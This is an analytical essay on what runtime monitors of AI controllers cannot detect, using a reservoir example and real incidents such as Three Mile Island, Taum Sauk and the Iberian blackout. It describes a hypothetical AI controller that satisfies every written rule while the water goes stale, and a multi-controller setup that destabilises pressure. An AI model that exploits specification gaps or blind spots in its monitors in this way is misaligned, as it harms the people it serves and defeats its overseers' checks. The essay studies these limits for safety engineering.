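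The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as the permitted range of a setting, and the system could enforce these with certainty because it could inspect each command before sending it. Another 24 limits applied to the results, such as water temperatures, and the system could not guarantee these because it relied on the networks' predictions. The AI met them most of the time, about as reliably as the conventional rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers had to revise them with Trane. The building's own control system also checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

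Later projects have been cautious about learning on live equipment. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the risk of overheating as a reason to train the AI in a simulator. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre, where the AI had learned from existing records. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

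The algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working sites, as *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* also concludes. A water company would learn less from the energy savings than from a list of the commands that local checks rejected, with the reason for each rejection and what the equipment did next.

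## What a monitor cannot detect

A list of the commands that local checks rejected would include only the faults those checks could recognise. A monitor can miss some failures even when it works exactly as designed. Some rules can be broken without any finite record showing it, and a safe tank and a dangerous one may produce the same readings. A warning may come only after a flood has become unavoidable. Several plants may also cause a failure together while each stays within its own limits.

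### Rules that never fail

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, for example that the gauge never show more than 9.8 m. Any violation appears at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. If the gauge shows 9.9 m at 2:14 a.m., the record up to 2:14 proves the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for example that a low tank eventually refill. However long the tank has stayed low, it might still refill tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation.

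In symbols, let σ be a complete run of the plant, which may go on forever, and let P be the set of runs that satisfy the rule. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. After step i, no continuation can make the run satisfy the rule. For a liveness property, every finite record has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

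A monitor needs three verdicts. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan use "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the rule "the gauge never shows more than 9.8 m", the verdict stays inconclusive until a violation and can't become true while the plant keeps running. Ten years without an alarm show only that the monitor has found no violation so far, though many people would take them to mean more. For the rule "the tank eventually refills", the verdict becomes true when the tank refills, but it can never become false.

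Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a system step by step and stops it just before a violation. He was writing about computer security, but the argument applies equally to systems that control pumps. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. It also can't observe future events. It must stop a run that would break the rule at the next step, even if a later event might put things right, because the system could halt before that event. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite time. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

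Engineers can sometimes get around this by enforcing a stricter safety property that guarantees what they want, but the stricter rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour. Schneider points out the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything. A monitor that never lets the pumps start would prevent an overflow, but it would also block all normal pumping.

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline is usually a better solution. Schneider cites an example from Gligor, who replaced "nobody is denied a resource forever" with a maximum waiting time. The water company could likewise require that the level return to 8 m within six hours of falling below 3 m. If six hours pass without a refill, a monitor can detect the violation from the record.

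However, a monitor cannot enforce every rule it can check. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. It compares a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure with a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor can enforce the first rule by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce the second, because that rule is broken when time passes without a delivery, and the monitor cannot block the passing of time. At the reservoir, a monitor that can only switch equipment off could enforce a ten-minute ban on pumping after a valve fault, but it could not refill the tank.

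A monitoring layer that can also start the pumps does better. Going from 3 m to 8 m takes 50 minutes at full power, so the monitor can wait 5 hours and 10 minutes before handing the pumps to the fallback controller. If the power is out or the supply main is empty, the tank still won't refill, and the monitor can only report the shortage. The six-hour limit is also partly arbitrary. Nobody in town would notice if the tank refilled one minute late, and a large fire could empty it in the fourth hour without breaking the rule.

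### Comparing one night with another

Suppose the company requires that the AI's pump settings depend on the level, the demand and the price of electricity, but not on which operator is on shift. On Monday, with Anna on duty, the AI fills the tank to 8.5 m by 4 a.m. Monday's record cannot show whether the AI broke the rule, because that depends on what it would have done on the same night with Ben on duty.

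Schneider discusses the corresponding problem in computer security, where a policy may forbid one piece of data from influencing another. Whether such influence occurred in a given run depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. Researchers now call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. A target such as "the tank is full by dawn on 99% of nights" is also a hyperproperty, because no single night can meet or miss it.

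One remedy is to keep old records and compare them. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for an ordinary rule can usually discard a record after checking it, whereas a monitor for hyperproperties has to store the runs it has seen and repeatedly check the growing set. One year of nightly records gives 66,430 pairs. A computer can easily compare that many, but very few will match in level, demand and price, and only those are informative about Anna and Ben.

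No amount of recorded data can settle some comparisons, such as the rule that for every night with Anna there is some night with Ben on which the pumps did the same thing. A missing match may turn up next week, and even if every night with Anna so far has a match, the next one may not. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) describes properties like this as non-monitorable, since no finite observation can lead to a conclusive verdict. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), checking rules that combine "for every" and "there is" in this way generally requires further knowledge of the system.

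With an AI controller, engineers may be able to get that knowledge by experiment. They can give a copy of the AI Monday's data with Ben's name in place of Anna's and compare the commands. This is a test rather than monitoring, and it covers only the nights they replay. It could also miss an indirect influence. If Ben acknowledges alarms faster than Anna, the AI might respond to that speed, and changing the name alone would not show this.

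### Different levels, same reading

Even if every rule had a deadline and concerned a single night, a monitor could not distinguish two situations that give it the same readings. Suppose the level gauge sticks at 6 m. The pumps may be off, with 6 m of water in the tank, or they may be running at full power, in which case the water will reach the brim 40 minutes after passing 6 m. The gauge shows 6 m every minute in both cases.

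This gauge gives the same readings during the flood as when the tank is healthy, so a monitor that reads only this gauge must respond the same way in both cases. It either misses the flood or raises a false alarm about a healthy tank. A more sophisticated rule, more computing power or more training data would not help, because thresholds, temporal rules and neural networks all compute their output from the readings, and identical readings produce identical outputs.

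Additional signals help by ruling out some innocent explanations. The table shows the innocent explanations that remain for a steady reading of 6 m as the monitor gains signals. In every row, the alternative is that the gauge is stuck and the tank is filling. At full power the pumps deliver 20 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 0.10 m a minute in a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres.

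| Signals available to the monitor | Why the level might really be steady |
|---|---|
| Gauge only | The pumps are off |
| Gauge and a command for full pumping | The pumps failed to start |
| Gauge, command and an inflow meter showing 20 m³ a minute | The town is drawing 20 m³ a minute |
| All of these and an outflow meter showing almost nothing | The tank is leaking as fast as it fills |

By the last row, the innocent explanation is far-fetched and would itself be an emergency, but the monitor can act without certainty. From the gauge and the command alone, it can calculate that five minutes of full pumping should raise the level by half a metre. If the reading has not changed, either the pumps or the gauge is suspect, unless demand is extraordinarily high. Stopping the pumps at 6 m does little harm, so the monitor should stop them and call somebody. A second gauge would make the diagnosis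 easier, unless frost has frozen both. Gauges do stick in practice, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

An ambiguous signal contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should, when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but it failed to close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, so it would have looked the same whether the valve was closed or stuck open. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, and the reactor lost coolant through the open valve for more than two hours.

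Another indirect measurement made things worse. The operators needed to know how much water was around the reactor core, but they were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the system's pressure. They worried that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged, which the full emergency supply would have prevented even with the valve open.

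At Three Mile Island, the indicator light alone could not reveal the open valve, but a monitor that combined pressurizer level and pressure might have. When a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the level rose while the pressure fell. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, had analysed that combination more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers should therefore look at all the signals a plant already has before concluding that a hazard is undetectable.

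The most direct improvement is to measure the physical result of a command. A switch on a valve can show its position, and a flow meter at the reservoir can show whether water is still coming in after a stop command. A monitor that treats "stop command sent" as "pumps stopped" has the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island. Position switches can also stick, so direct measurement reduces the ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. When readings may be falsified, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that the safety guarantee holds only if there are enough trustworthy measurements to determine the safety-relevant quantity.

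### Slow drift inside the limits

A gauge that fails gradually is harder to catch than one that sticks. Suppose the reservoir's gauge starts out accurate but reads a further millimetre too low each day. Every reading would look normal, and a check for sudden jumps would not detect the drift. After 200 days the error reaches 0.2 m, the full allowance that engineers made for gauge error. After a year it is 0.365 m, so when the gauge shows just under 9.3 m, the true level is about 9.67 m. The pumps can add another 0.5 m before they stop, which is enough to bring the water to 10.17 m, 0.17 m over the brim.

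Flow meters are little help in detecting slow drift in a tank's level sensor. If 3,000 cubic metres pass through the tank in a day and the meters are wrong by 1%, the calculated change in volume could be off by 30 cubic metres, or 0.15 m of level, which would hide a drift of 1 mm a day. A person who measured the level with a tape once a month would find an error of about 3 cm, long before it became dangerous.

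Comparing the gauge with reality helps only if people draw the right conclusion from the difference. Staff at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water to a mountaintop reservoir, knew their readings were wrong. In September 2005 they compared the sensors with the visible water level and added 0.4 feet to the readings. In October they found that the pipe protecting the sensors had moved and that the readings were still too low, so they lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet. In December the pumps overfilled the reservoir anyway, and its wall gave way.

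The operator later testified that "I had false indications that morning" and that he had not known the readings were inaccurate, St. Louis Public Radio (2007) reported. A fixed correction works only while the error stays the same size, which nobody should have expected of sensors that had come loose. The separate safety sensors meant to shut down the pumps were too high to be effective. The engineering firm RIZZO puts one of them at an elevation of 1,597.7 feet. The lowest point of the wall was at 1,597.0 feet, so water would have run over the wall before reaching that sensor.

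The plant's behaviour can drift as well, even with perfect gauges. The AI might gradually learn to save money by keeping less water in the tank. Over a year, the lowest level on a typical night could fall from 5 m to 3.5 m. No monitor would raise an alarm, because the written limit is 3 m, but the town would have 300 cubic metres less water in reserve for a burst main.

A rule about trends can catch slow drift if it has a fixed reference, such as the same month in the year before the AI took over. A reference that is updated from recent readings is much weaker. For example, if the monitor accepts any month that is no more than 3% below the previous one, the level can fall by 31% in twelve months, from 5 m to just under 3.5 m, without breaking the rule. But a fixed reference goes out of date when the town grows or the company replaces its pumps. Somebody then has to decide whether the plant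 has drifted or normal operation has changed, and the readings alone may not be enough to tell.

### Detection that comes too late

A monitor with the right rule and the right readings can still fail if its verdict comes too late. Abate and colleagues describe this problem in physical systems, which may no longer be able to satisfy the rule by the time the monitor detects that a violation is coming. The 9.3 m threshold at the reservoir already allows for this.

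The problem comes back whenever a monitor needs time to recognise a fault. For instance, the check for a stuck gauge needs five minutes of full pumping without any change in the reading. If the gauge sticks at 6 m, the true level is at most 6.2 m at that moment, 6.7 m when the monitor stops the pumps and 7.1 m when the water stops coming in, which still leaves the tank far from full.

If the gauge sticks at 9.2 m, the same calculation gives 9.4 m, then 9.9 m, then 10.3 m. The monitor detects the fault exactly as designed, and the tank still overflows. The check protects the tank only if the gauge sticks at 8.9 m or below:

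8.9 + 0.2 + 0.10 × (5 + 4) = 10 m

Shortening the wait to two minutes raises this limit to 9.2 m, but the reading may stay flat that long for harmless reasons, so the company would get more false alarms. Running the pumps more slowly once the gauge passes 8.9 m might be a better solution. The pumps would then add less water during the wait, although filling would take longer and the expected rise would be harder to recognise. When engineers judge a detection method, they need to consider both its accuracy and the state the plant could reach before the method produces a result.

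Taum Sauk shows how little time there can be once a structure fails. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Independent Panel of Consultants, the breach widened quickly and the whole upper reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. It held 4,350 acre-feet, or more than 5 million cubic metres. An alarm at the breach could have helped people downstream escape, but stopping the pumps then would not have saved the reservoir.

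Prediction reduces this limitation. Like black-box Simplex, the design by Abate and colleagues checks a whole plan before the plant carries out the plan's first command. The plan may take the plant outside the region where the fallback is known to be safe, provided it leads back there. To save computing time, engineers often have the monitor assume a wider range of outcomes than is possible, but the monitor then rejects more plans that are actually safe.

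A calculation cannot predict an event that its model omits, such as a failing wall. Other hazards cannot be measured quickly. A standard laboratory test for bacteria in drinking water takes about a day because the bacteria need time to grow, and by then the town has drunk the water. The water company can measure chlorine every minute instead. A drop in chlorine is a useful early warning, but water with enough chlorine can still be unsafe.

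### Every site within its limits

The examples so far concern one tank. Suppose three reservoirs draw water from the same main, and each site has an AI controller that adjusts its pumps to keep the pressure in the main at a target. Each controller calculates its correction as if it were the only one acting. When the pressure is 0.1 bar too low, each controller cuts its pumping by enough to raise the pressure by 0.1 bar. Together they raise it by 0.3 bar, which leaves it 0.2 bar too high. The next round of corrections leaves it 0.4 bar too low, and the round after that leaves it 0.8 bar too high.

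When n controllers each correct the full pressure error, every round multiplies the error by 1 − n. One controller removes the error, two keep it swinging back and forth, and three or more make it grow. Meanwhile, the water in every tank can stay well below 9.3 m, and every command would have been correct if no other controller had acted. Engineers could set each controller to correct only a third of the error. That would remove the error in one round with three reservoirs and shrink it each round with four or five, but with six the pressure would swing indefinitely again.

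More local monitors would not help. Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce only the combination of their separate rules, so if no local rule covers the pressure in the main, they will miss the problem however many there are.

The RAND simulations of a power grid are the most detailed example of this in the available evidence. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) adapts a model that other researchers published in 2020. In the model, generating companies choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much electricity to take on for their customers. Each tries to do well for itself, and everyone is penalized if supply and demand don't match. The team measured the whole grid's performance with a single number, the participants' combined welfare.

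In each round of the model, one randomly chosen operator reconsiders its plan, unless a network fault has cut it off. The probability that the operator chooses action a is proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is the action's payoff. A larger T makes better actions more likely. If T times the payoff is 3 higher for one action than for another, the better action is about 20 times as likely, but by design the operator will still occasionally choose the worse one.

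In simulations by Tapia and colleagues, operators with AI could choose from their full range of actions, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. They tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled operators of each type, and also six of only one type. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

With few AI-enabled operators, welfare rose steadily and stayed high, although it rose slowly with only one of each type. With more of them, welfare rose faster, but more runs later dropped towards a much worse state. In the team's version of the original model, where all operators had the full range, the best value was close to zero and the bad state was at about −4.5 million. No run that settled in the bad state returned to the best value.

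RAND's summary for general readers attributes the decline partly to confusion among operators without AI, but the working paper explains it differently. An operator with a full range of actions occasionally makes a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to compensate for it or may make another. Operators with a narrow range can only make small mistakes, so they seem to stabilise the grid. The paper's explanation is more convincing because it follows from how the model works, and operators in the model don't interpret each other's behaviour.

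The team also tested AI that let operators decide more often, lose their connection half as often, or pick the best option more reliably. None of these caused a similar decline. Limiting AI-enabled operators to actions near their current one also prevented the decline, but the grid's performance then settled at a much worse level, about −970,000, compared with about −15,000 in the runs with few AI-enabled operators and no such limit.

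These results deserve some caution because the working paper has not been through formal peer review and the team could not fully reproduce the original model's results. "AI" in the simulation means little more than a wider choice of actions, so people with the same choice would have caused the same decline. The model also has no overloaded lines or failing substations, so it can show a loss of welfare but not a blackout. The model does support the narrower point that a local monitor checking only whether each action was allowed would have approved all the choices that led to the bad state, because every choice came from the set of actions the model allowed.

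A monitor for the whole network could detect both the swinging pressure in the water main and the falling welfare in the simulated grid. But detection might not be enough to restore the grid. Tapia and colleagues suggest that recovery might require a central authority that can get several operators to change course at the same time. A network-wide monitor would need prompt data from every site and authority over equipment that may belong to different companies. It could also miss problems outside its own network. If a hundred water companies all start their pumps when electricity gets cheap at 2 a.m., the power grid that supplies them may become unstable even though each water network is stable.

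## Whether a monitor checks the intent or only the specification

A monitor could have accurate gauges, respond quickly and cover the whole network, and still approve something the town doesn't want. It checks the plant against a written rule, and the rule may leave out part of what the water company and its customers wanted.

### From intent to specification

Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave published a reference model in 2000 that helps to locate such omissions. A requirement, R, states what should be true in the world, such as "no water spills from the tank". A specification, S, is a statement in terms that the equipment can measure and control, such as "send the stop command once the gauge shows 9.3 m". Domain assumptions, W, are beliefs about the physical world that link the specification to the requirement. A design is sound on paper if

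W, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from W and S together. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) writes a system's safety argument in the same form and lists the assumptions separately, so that engineers can ask what would make each one false.

At the reservoir, W has at least four parts. The gauge reads at most 0.2 m too low, the pumps raise the level by at most 0.10 m a minute, they stop within 4 minutes, and water has no other way into the tank. If all of this holds, stopping the pumps at 9.3 m prevents a spill. If a second inlet leaks, the tank may overflow even if the monitor sends the same command at the same reading.

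Intent is what the responsible people want the system to achieve and avoid, whether or not they have written it down. The requirement R is their attempt to write it down. Let R also stand for the set of plant runs that satisfy the requirement, and I for the set of runs those people would accept. R fails to capture the intent if it contains a run outside I. The opposite mistake, leaving an acceptable run out of R, leads to needless interventions.

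| Gap | Example at the reservoir | What the monitor detects |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour breaks S | The pumps keep running after the gauge shows 9.3 m | The violation, provided the signals are good enough |
| W is false | New pumps raise the level by 0.15 m a minute | Nothing, unless somebody has added a check on the fill rate |
| R misses part of the intent | The tank neither spills nor runs dry, but the water goes stale | Nothing, because no rule mentions stale water |

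Engineers can also make a mistake in deriving R from W and S, for instance by forgetting that a minute passes between two readings. A colleague can catch that mistake by checking the derivation on paper before anyone installs the pumps.

False assumptions are harder to find because the instrument may be working correctly. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that was also used for firefighting. An alarm sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could make another supply available. One day somebody shut off the water by mistake, but pressure remained trapped in the line and the alarm did not sound. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but its designers wanted to know whether water was available, and they had assumed that it would be as long as the pressure held.

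### Water that goes stale

The reservoir's AI controller can fail even when every assumption is true. Suppose the company builds a second reservoir lower down the hill and lets the AI run the pumps at both. Lifting water to the lower one takes less electricity, so the AI supplies most of the town from there. It keeps the upper reservoir at a steady 8 m, and the town draws only 100 cubic metres a day from it instead of 3,000.

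At 8 m the upper tank holds 1,600 cubic metres. Dividing this by the daily flow gives the average time T that water spends in the tank, which rises from about 13 hours to 16 days. All that time the chlorine that keeps bacteria from growing is breaking down. Say that fresh water arrives with 0.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre and that chlorine in the tank decays at a rate of 0.3 per day, which removes about a quarter of it in a day. In a well-mixed tank with a steady flow, the chlorine coming in must balance the chlorine that leaves or decays, so the concentration settles at

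C = 0.6 / (1 + 0.3 × T)

with T in days. That is 0.52 milligrams per litre with the old flow and 0.10 with the new one. If the company's chemists want at least 0.2, the water falls below their minimum about four days after the AI changes its pumping.

Throughout those four days the gauge shows 8 m, between the lower limit of 3 m and the threshold of 9.3 m. Every command keeps the plant inside the recoverable set. The record looks better than before because the level no longer swings up and down. If the company's written requirement was that the tank should neither overflow nor run dry, the AI has met it at a lower cost.

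Nobody had written a rule about freshness because the old on-off controller had made one unnecessary. It let the water level swing widely, which also replaced much of the water every day. Engineers who replace a simple controller with one that minimises cost can lose protections they didn't know they had.

Suppose instead that the company had written "the water supplied is safe to drink" among its requirements. The stale water would have violated R, and the mistake would be in the step from W and S to R, because a limit on the water level doesn't ensure that the water has enough chlorine. An engineer who checked that step might have noticed the mistake before the AI was switched on. This is a good reason to write down broad requirements even when no sensor can measure them.

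The obvious fix is to add a chlorine meter at the outlet and require its reading to stay at or above 0.2. The monitor can then enforce this by handing the pumps to the fallback controller, which brings fresh water into the tank. But the AI still saves money by keeping the flow through the upper tank as small as the rules allow. A flow of 240 cubic metres a day gives an average water age of 6.7 days and a reading of exactly 0.2. Chlorine keeps decaying in the pipes, so water reaching a house one day's flow from the tank has a chlorine level of about 0.15.

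The company could then add a limit at the farthest tap. The AI might meet it by replacing the water in short, fast bursts, which stir up sediment and turn the water brown, and the company would then add a rule about bursts. Each rule makes R match the intent more closely, but it addresses a failure that somebody has already imagined or suffered, so adding rules doesn't show that the list is complete.

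This is common outside waterworks too. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, criticise the assumption that engineers can settle requirements at the start of a project. They write that engineers working on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterwards.

### The argument, premise by premise

The stale water illustrates a more general argument:

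1. A monitor's verdict depends only on the signals it reads and the rule it applies to them.
2. People choose that rule, or the data from which a program learns it, before the monitor gives its verdict.
3. What those people want includes things they haven't written down, and some that they would recognise only after seeing them go wrong.
4. Some behaviour can therefore satisfy the rule and still be unwanted.
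5. When this happens, the monitor's verdict of "no violation" is correct, but it doesn't show that people got what they wanted.

The first premise is close to a definition of a monitor. The second allows for rules that nobody wrote by hand, such as a neural network trained on examples of good and bad nights. The third is a claim about people, and how well it holds depends on the equipment. One pressure limit covers nearly everything an engineer wants from a boiler's safety valve, so there is little room for a gap between the specification and the intent, but a town wants much more from its water supply than any one number can express.

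The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third alone. Leaving a wish unwritten does no harm if the controller never acts against it, as with the old pump rule. An AI that searches thousands of permitted settings for the cheapest is more likely to find one that conflicts with the wish, because nothing in its search excludes settings that nobody thought to forbid.

The overflow monitor is still useful because it protects the road below the tank from flooding, which is a large part of what the town wants. But connecting the rule to the town's intent takes a separate argument, and a clean record from the monitor cannot provide it.

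### How often the specification is at fault

*Out of Control*, a booklet by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 control-system incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, or 15 incidents. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%.

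The figure is weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis from its 1995 first edition, so the incidents are at least three decades old. The booklet uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and incidents that suit this purpose may not be typical. "Inadequate specification" could also include both forgotten requirements and wrong beliefs about the plant. The figure does support the claim that equipment built by good engineers can fail while meeting its specification. The incidents caused by later changes are also relevant, because a change to the plant can make an old assumption false, as the larger pumps did at the reservoir.

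Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined causes in more detail, using software errors that teams found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo counted as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each error from the program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in how the teams worked.

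In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but carried it out wrongly. In others, it lacked a necessary operation, often a check on whether incoming data were reasonable, or had a wrong value in a condition or limit. The main human cause of all these faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. Safety-related errors tended to originate earlier than errors without safety consequences, which more often came from the design phase.

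In the study, faults that were wrong conditions or limits had a 73% chance of being safety-related. This finding applies directly to monitors, which consist largely of conditions and limits.

The same data can be read more hopefully, because the teams found these errors before anyone relied on the software. Testing can reveal a missing requirement if someone notices a wrong result, even when the program passes every written check. A later NASA analysis still attributes 40% of software errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and situations nobody anticipated. Neither study measured monitors, and spacecraft differ from water tanks, but both studies make the third premise hard to dismiss.

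In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Rushby explains that two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks, with the healthier one in charge. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. The backup systems stayed idle because they were designed to step in only when both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

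Rushby traces the problem to the requirements, so a monitor that checked the computers against their detailed requirements would have detected no fault. He suggests monitoring properties closer to the system's purpose, such as a minimum amount of fuel in the tanks that feed the engines. Similarly, the water company would measure chlorine at the taps as well as the level in the tank. Such a rule covers many causes, including some that nobody listed, but only for the outcome that somebody chose to measure.

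### Protective devices in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's findings. The panel blames many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting. It does not list AI among them, but the case is relevant here because devices meant to protect individual plants helped bring down the grid.

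The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators that absorb it hold the voltage down. Many of Spain's renewable plants ran with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW. In the last minute or so before the collapse, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that they therefore absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. A monitor that checked each plant's power factor would have found it as agreed even while the voltage was rising.

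The protection first acted at 12:32:57, when it disconnected a transformer near Granada because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation offline. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz totalling 727 MW went offline, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds. Each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage further and triggered the next one. POWER reports that the automatic defence plans, which cut off some customers to save the rest of the system, worked as designed but could not stop the cascade. More than 50 million people lost electricity.

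Disconnecting a single plant at high voltage is sensible because it protects expensive equipment. The rule depends on an unstated assumption that the grid can manage without that plant, which is reasonable when one plant disconnects but false when dozens disconnect together. No plant's own monitor had the information to distinguish the two cases.

But some of the failures were simpler. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), many plants disconnected before the voltage reached the threshold specified at their grid connection, and some had protection settings below the regulatory limits. Here the devices followed their settings, but the settings broke the written rules, which a comparison of the two could have revealed. Several conventional generators also breached their specification by supplying less than 75% of the reactive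 power requested of them at critical moments, and grid operators could not see the shortfall in real time.

Missing data make it hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Several plant owners said they had no fault records, and the panel could not explain some of the disconnections. The panel now recommends reviewing protection settings, replacing fixed power factors with active voltage control, and improving real-time information, pv magazine reports. Like the chlorine limit, these are specifications people write after seeing what the old ones allowed.

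### Checking the assumptions as well

A defender of monitoring could reply that if engineers have listed the assumptions in W, a monitor can check many of them as rules. At the reservoir, the monitor could divide the tank's inflow by its floor area to find how fast the water is rising. An inflow of 30 cubic metres a minute would reveal the larger pumps, and the monitor could lower its threshold to 9.05 m before any water spills.

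Rushby recommends this approach and expects violated assumptions to be the main source of software failure in certified systems. A false assumption isn't always dangerous, since the larger pumps pose no threat while the tank is half empty. The monitor might therefore only log the violation at first and intervene later if there are clearer signs of trouble.

Monitors can't check some assumptions, though. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. A unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and the restart program assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby doubts that a monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because engineers often can't detect which components are faulty.

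A check can also rest on a false assumption. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when the display system received a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second. The reading was correct, but the system treated it as implausible and reset itself, so the pilots lost their instruments. The people who wrote the check had assumed that an aircraft would never roll that fast.

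Better sensors or better checks might overcome some of these practical limits. But checking W more thoroughly would not have revealed the stale water, because the gauge was accurate, the pumps were the expected size, and every part of W was true.

Rushby also discusses a stronger version of the reply, in which a monitor learns what is normal from records of past behaviour or tests and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. The upper tank used to fill and empty every day, so such a monitor could have flagged within days that the level was hardly moving, even if nobody had thought of chlorine.

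It would also raise an alarm at most of the changes for which the company bought the AI. The monitor can report that filling at 3 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. is unusual and that a still tank is unusual, but someone who knows what the tank is for has to decide that the first is good and the second is bad. If the company builds the model of normal behaviour from tests of the new AI, a still tank will count as normal and the monitor won't report it.

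### People who recognise a bad outcome

People can often tell that something is wrong without a rule. An operator knows that customers won't accept brown water, even if no specification mentions it. Because the intent is people's own, this ability is the most serious challenge to the idea that oversight can check only what someone wrote down.

Oversight can go beyond the specification when a person checks the intent, but this adds little to the monitor unless that person has the right information. An operator who sees a steady reading of 8 m on a screen has no more information than the monitor. Customers don't help either, because water with less chlorine may taste better. The first person to recognise the problem could be a doctor with several sick patients, and by then the system has already failed to meet the intent.

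People are best at recognising unwanted outcomes that develop slowly, do limited harm at first and leave visible traces. If the water is cloudy on Tuesday, the company can take complaints, investigate and change the rules by Friday, but it has no time to do this for a tank that will overflow in five minutes.

People may also disagree about what counts as success. A finance manager might be satisfied with water that meets the legal minimum, while a public-health officer wants a margin. A monitor can't settle this, so the company has to decide whose judgement counts. It will usually then write the decision down as a new limit, which the monitor can check.

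### A language model as judge

A large language model could make some of these judgements. Engineers would give it a purpose in ordinary language, such as "supply the town with safe water at a reasonable cost, without floods or shortages", rather than a fixed limit. Every hour it would receive a summary of the plant's state and the AI controller's latest plan, and judge whether the plan served that purpose.

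This goes further than checking assumptions, because the model may apply knowledge that the water company never wrote down. Many texts about water supply discuss the loss of chlorine in storage tanks. A model trained on them could plausibly flag the upper tank from its level and outflow alone, without any rule about chlorine. People still chose the model and the wording of the purpose, so the second premise of the argument holds, but the rule is now much broader than anything an engineer would write by hand.

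The drawback is that nobody has verified how the model interprets the purpose. The stated purpose doesn't specify whether water with 0.25 milligrams of chlorine per litre is "safe" if supplying it cuts the electricity bill by a tenth, so the model's output depends on a threshold that nobody at the company chose or approved. That threshold may shift when engineers reword the purpose or install a new version of the model. The model's interpretation may well be closer to the intent than a written rule such as "9.3 m", but it is harder to inspect.

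Engineers could test the judge on past situations where they agree on the answer, such as floods, dry tanks and, by now, stale water. Good results would be encouraging, but the tests can cover only situations the engineers have thought of, which might not include the brown water. Like any monitor, the judge is also limited to the signals in its summary.

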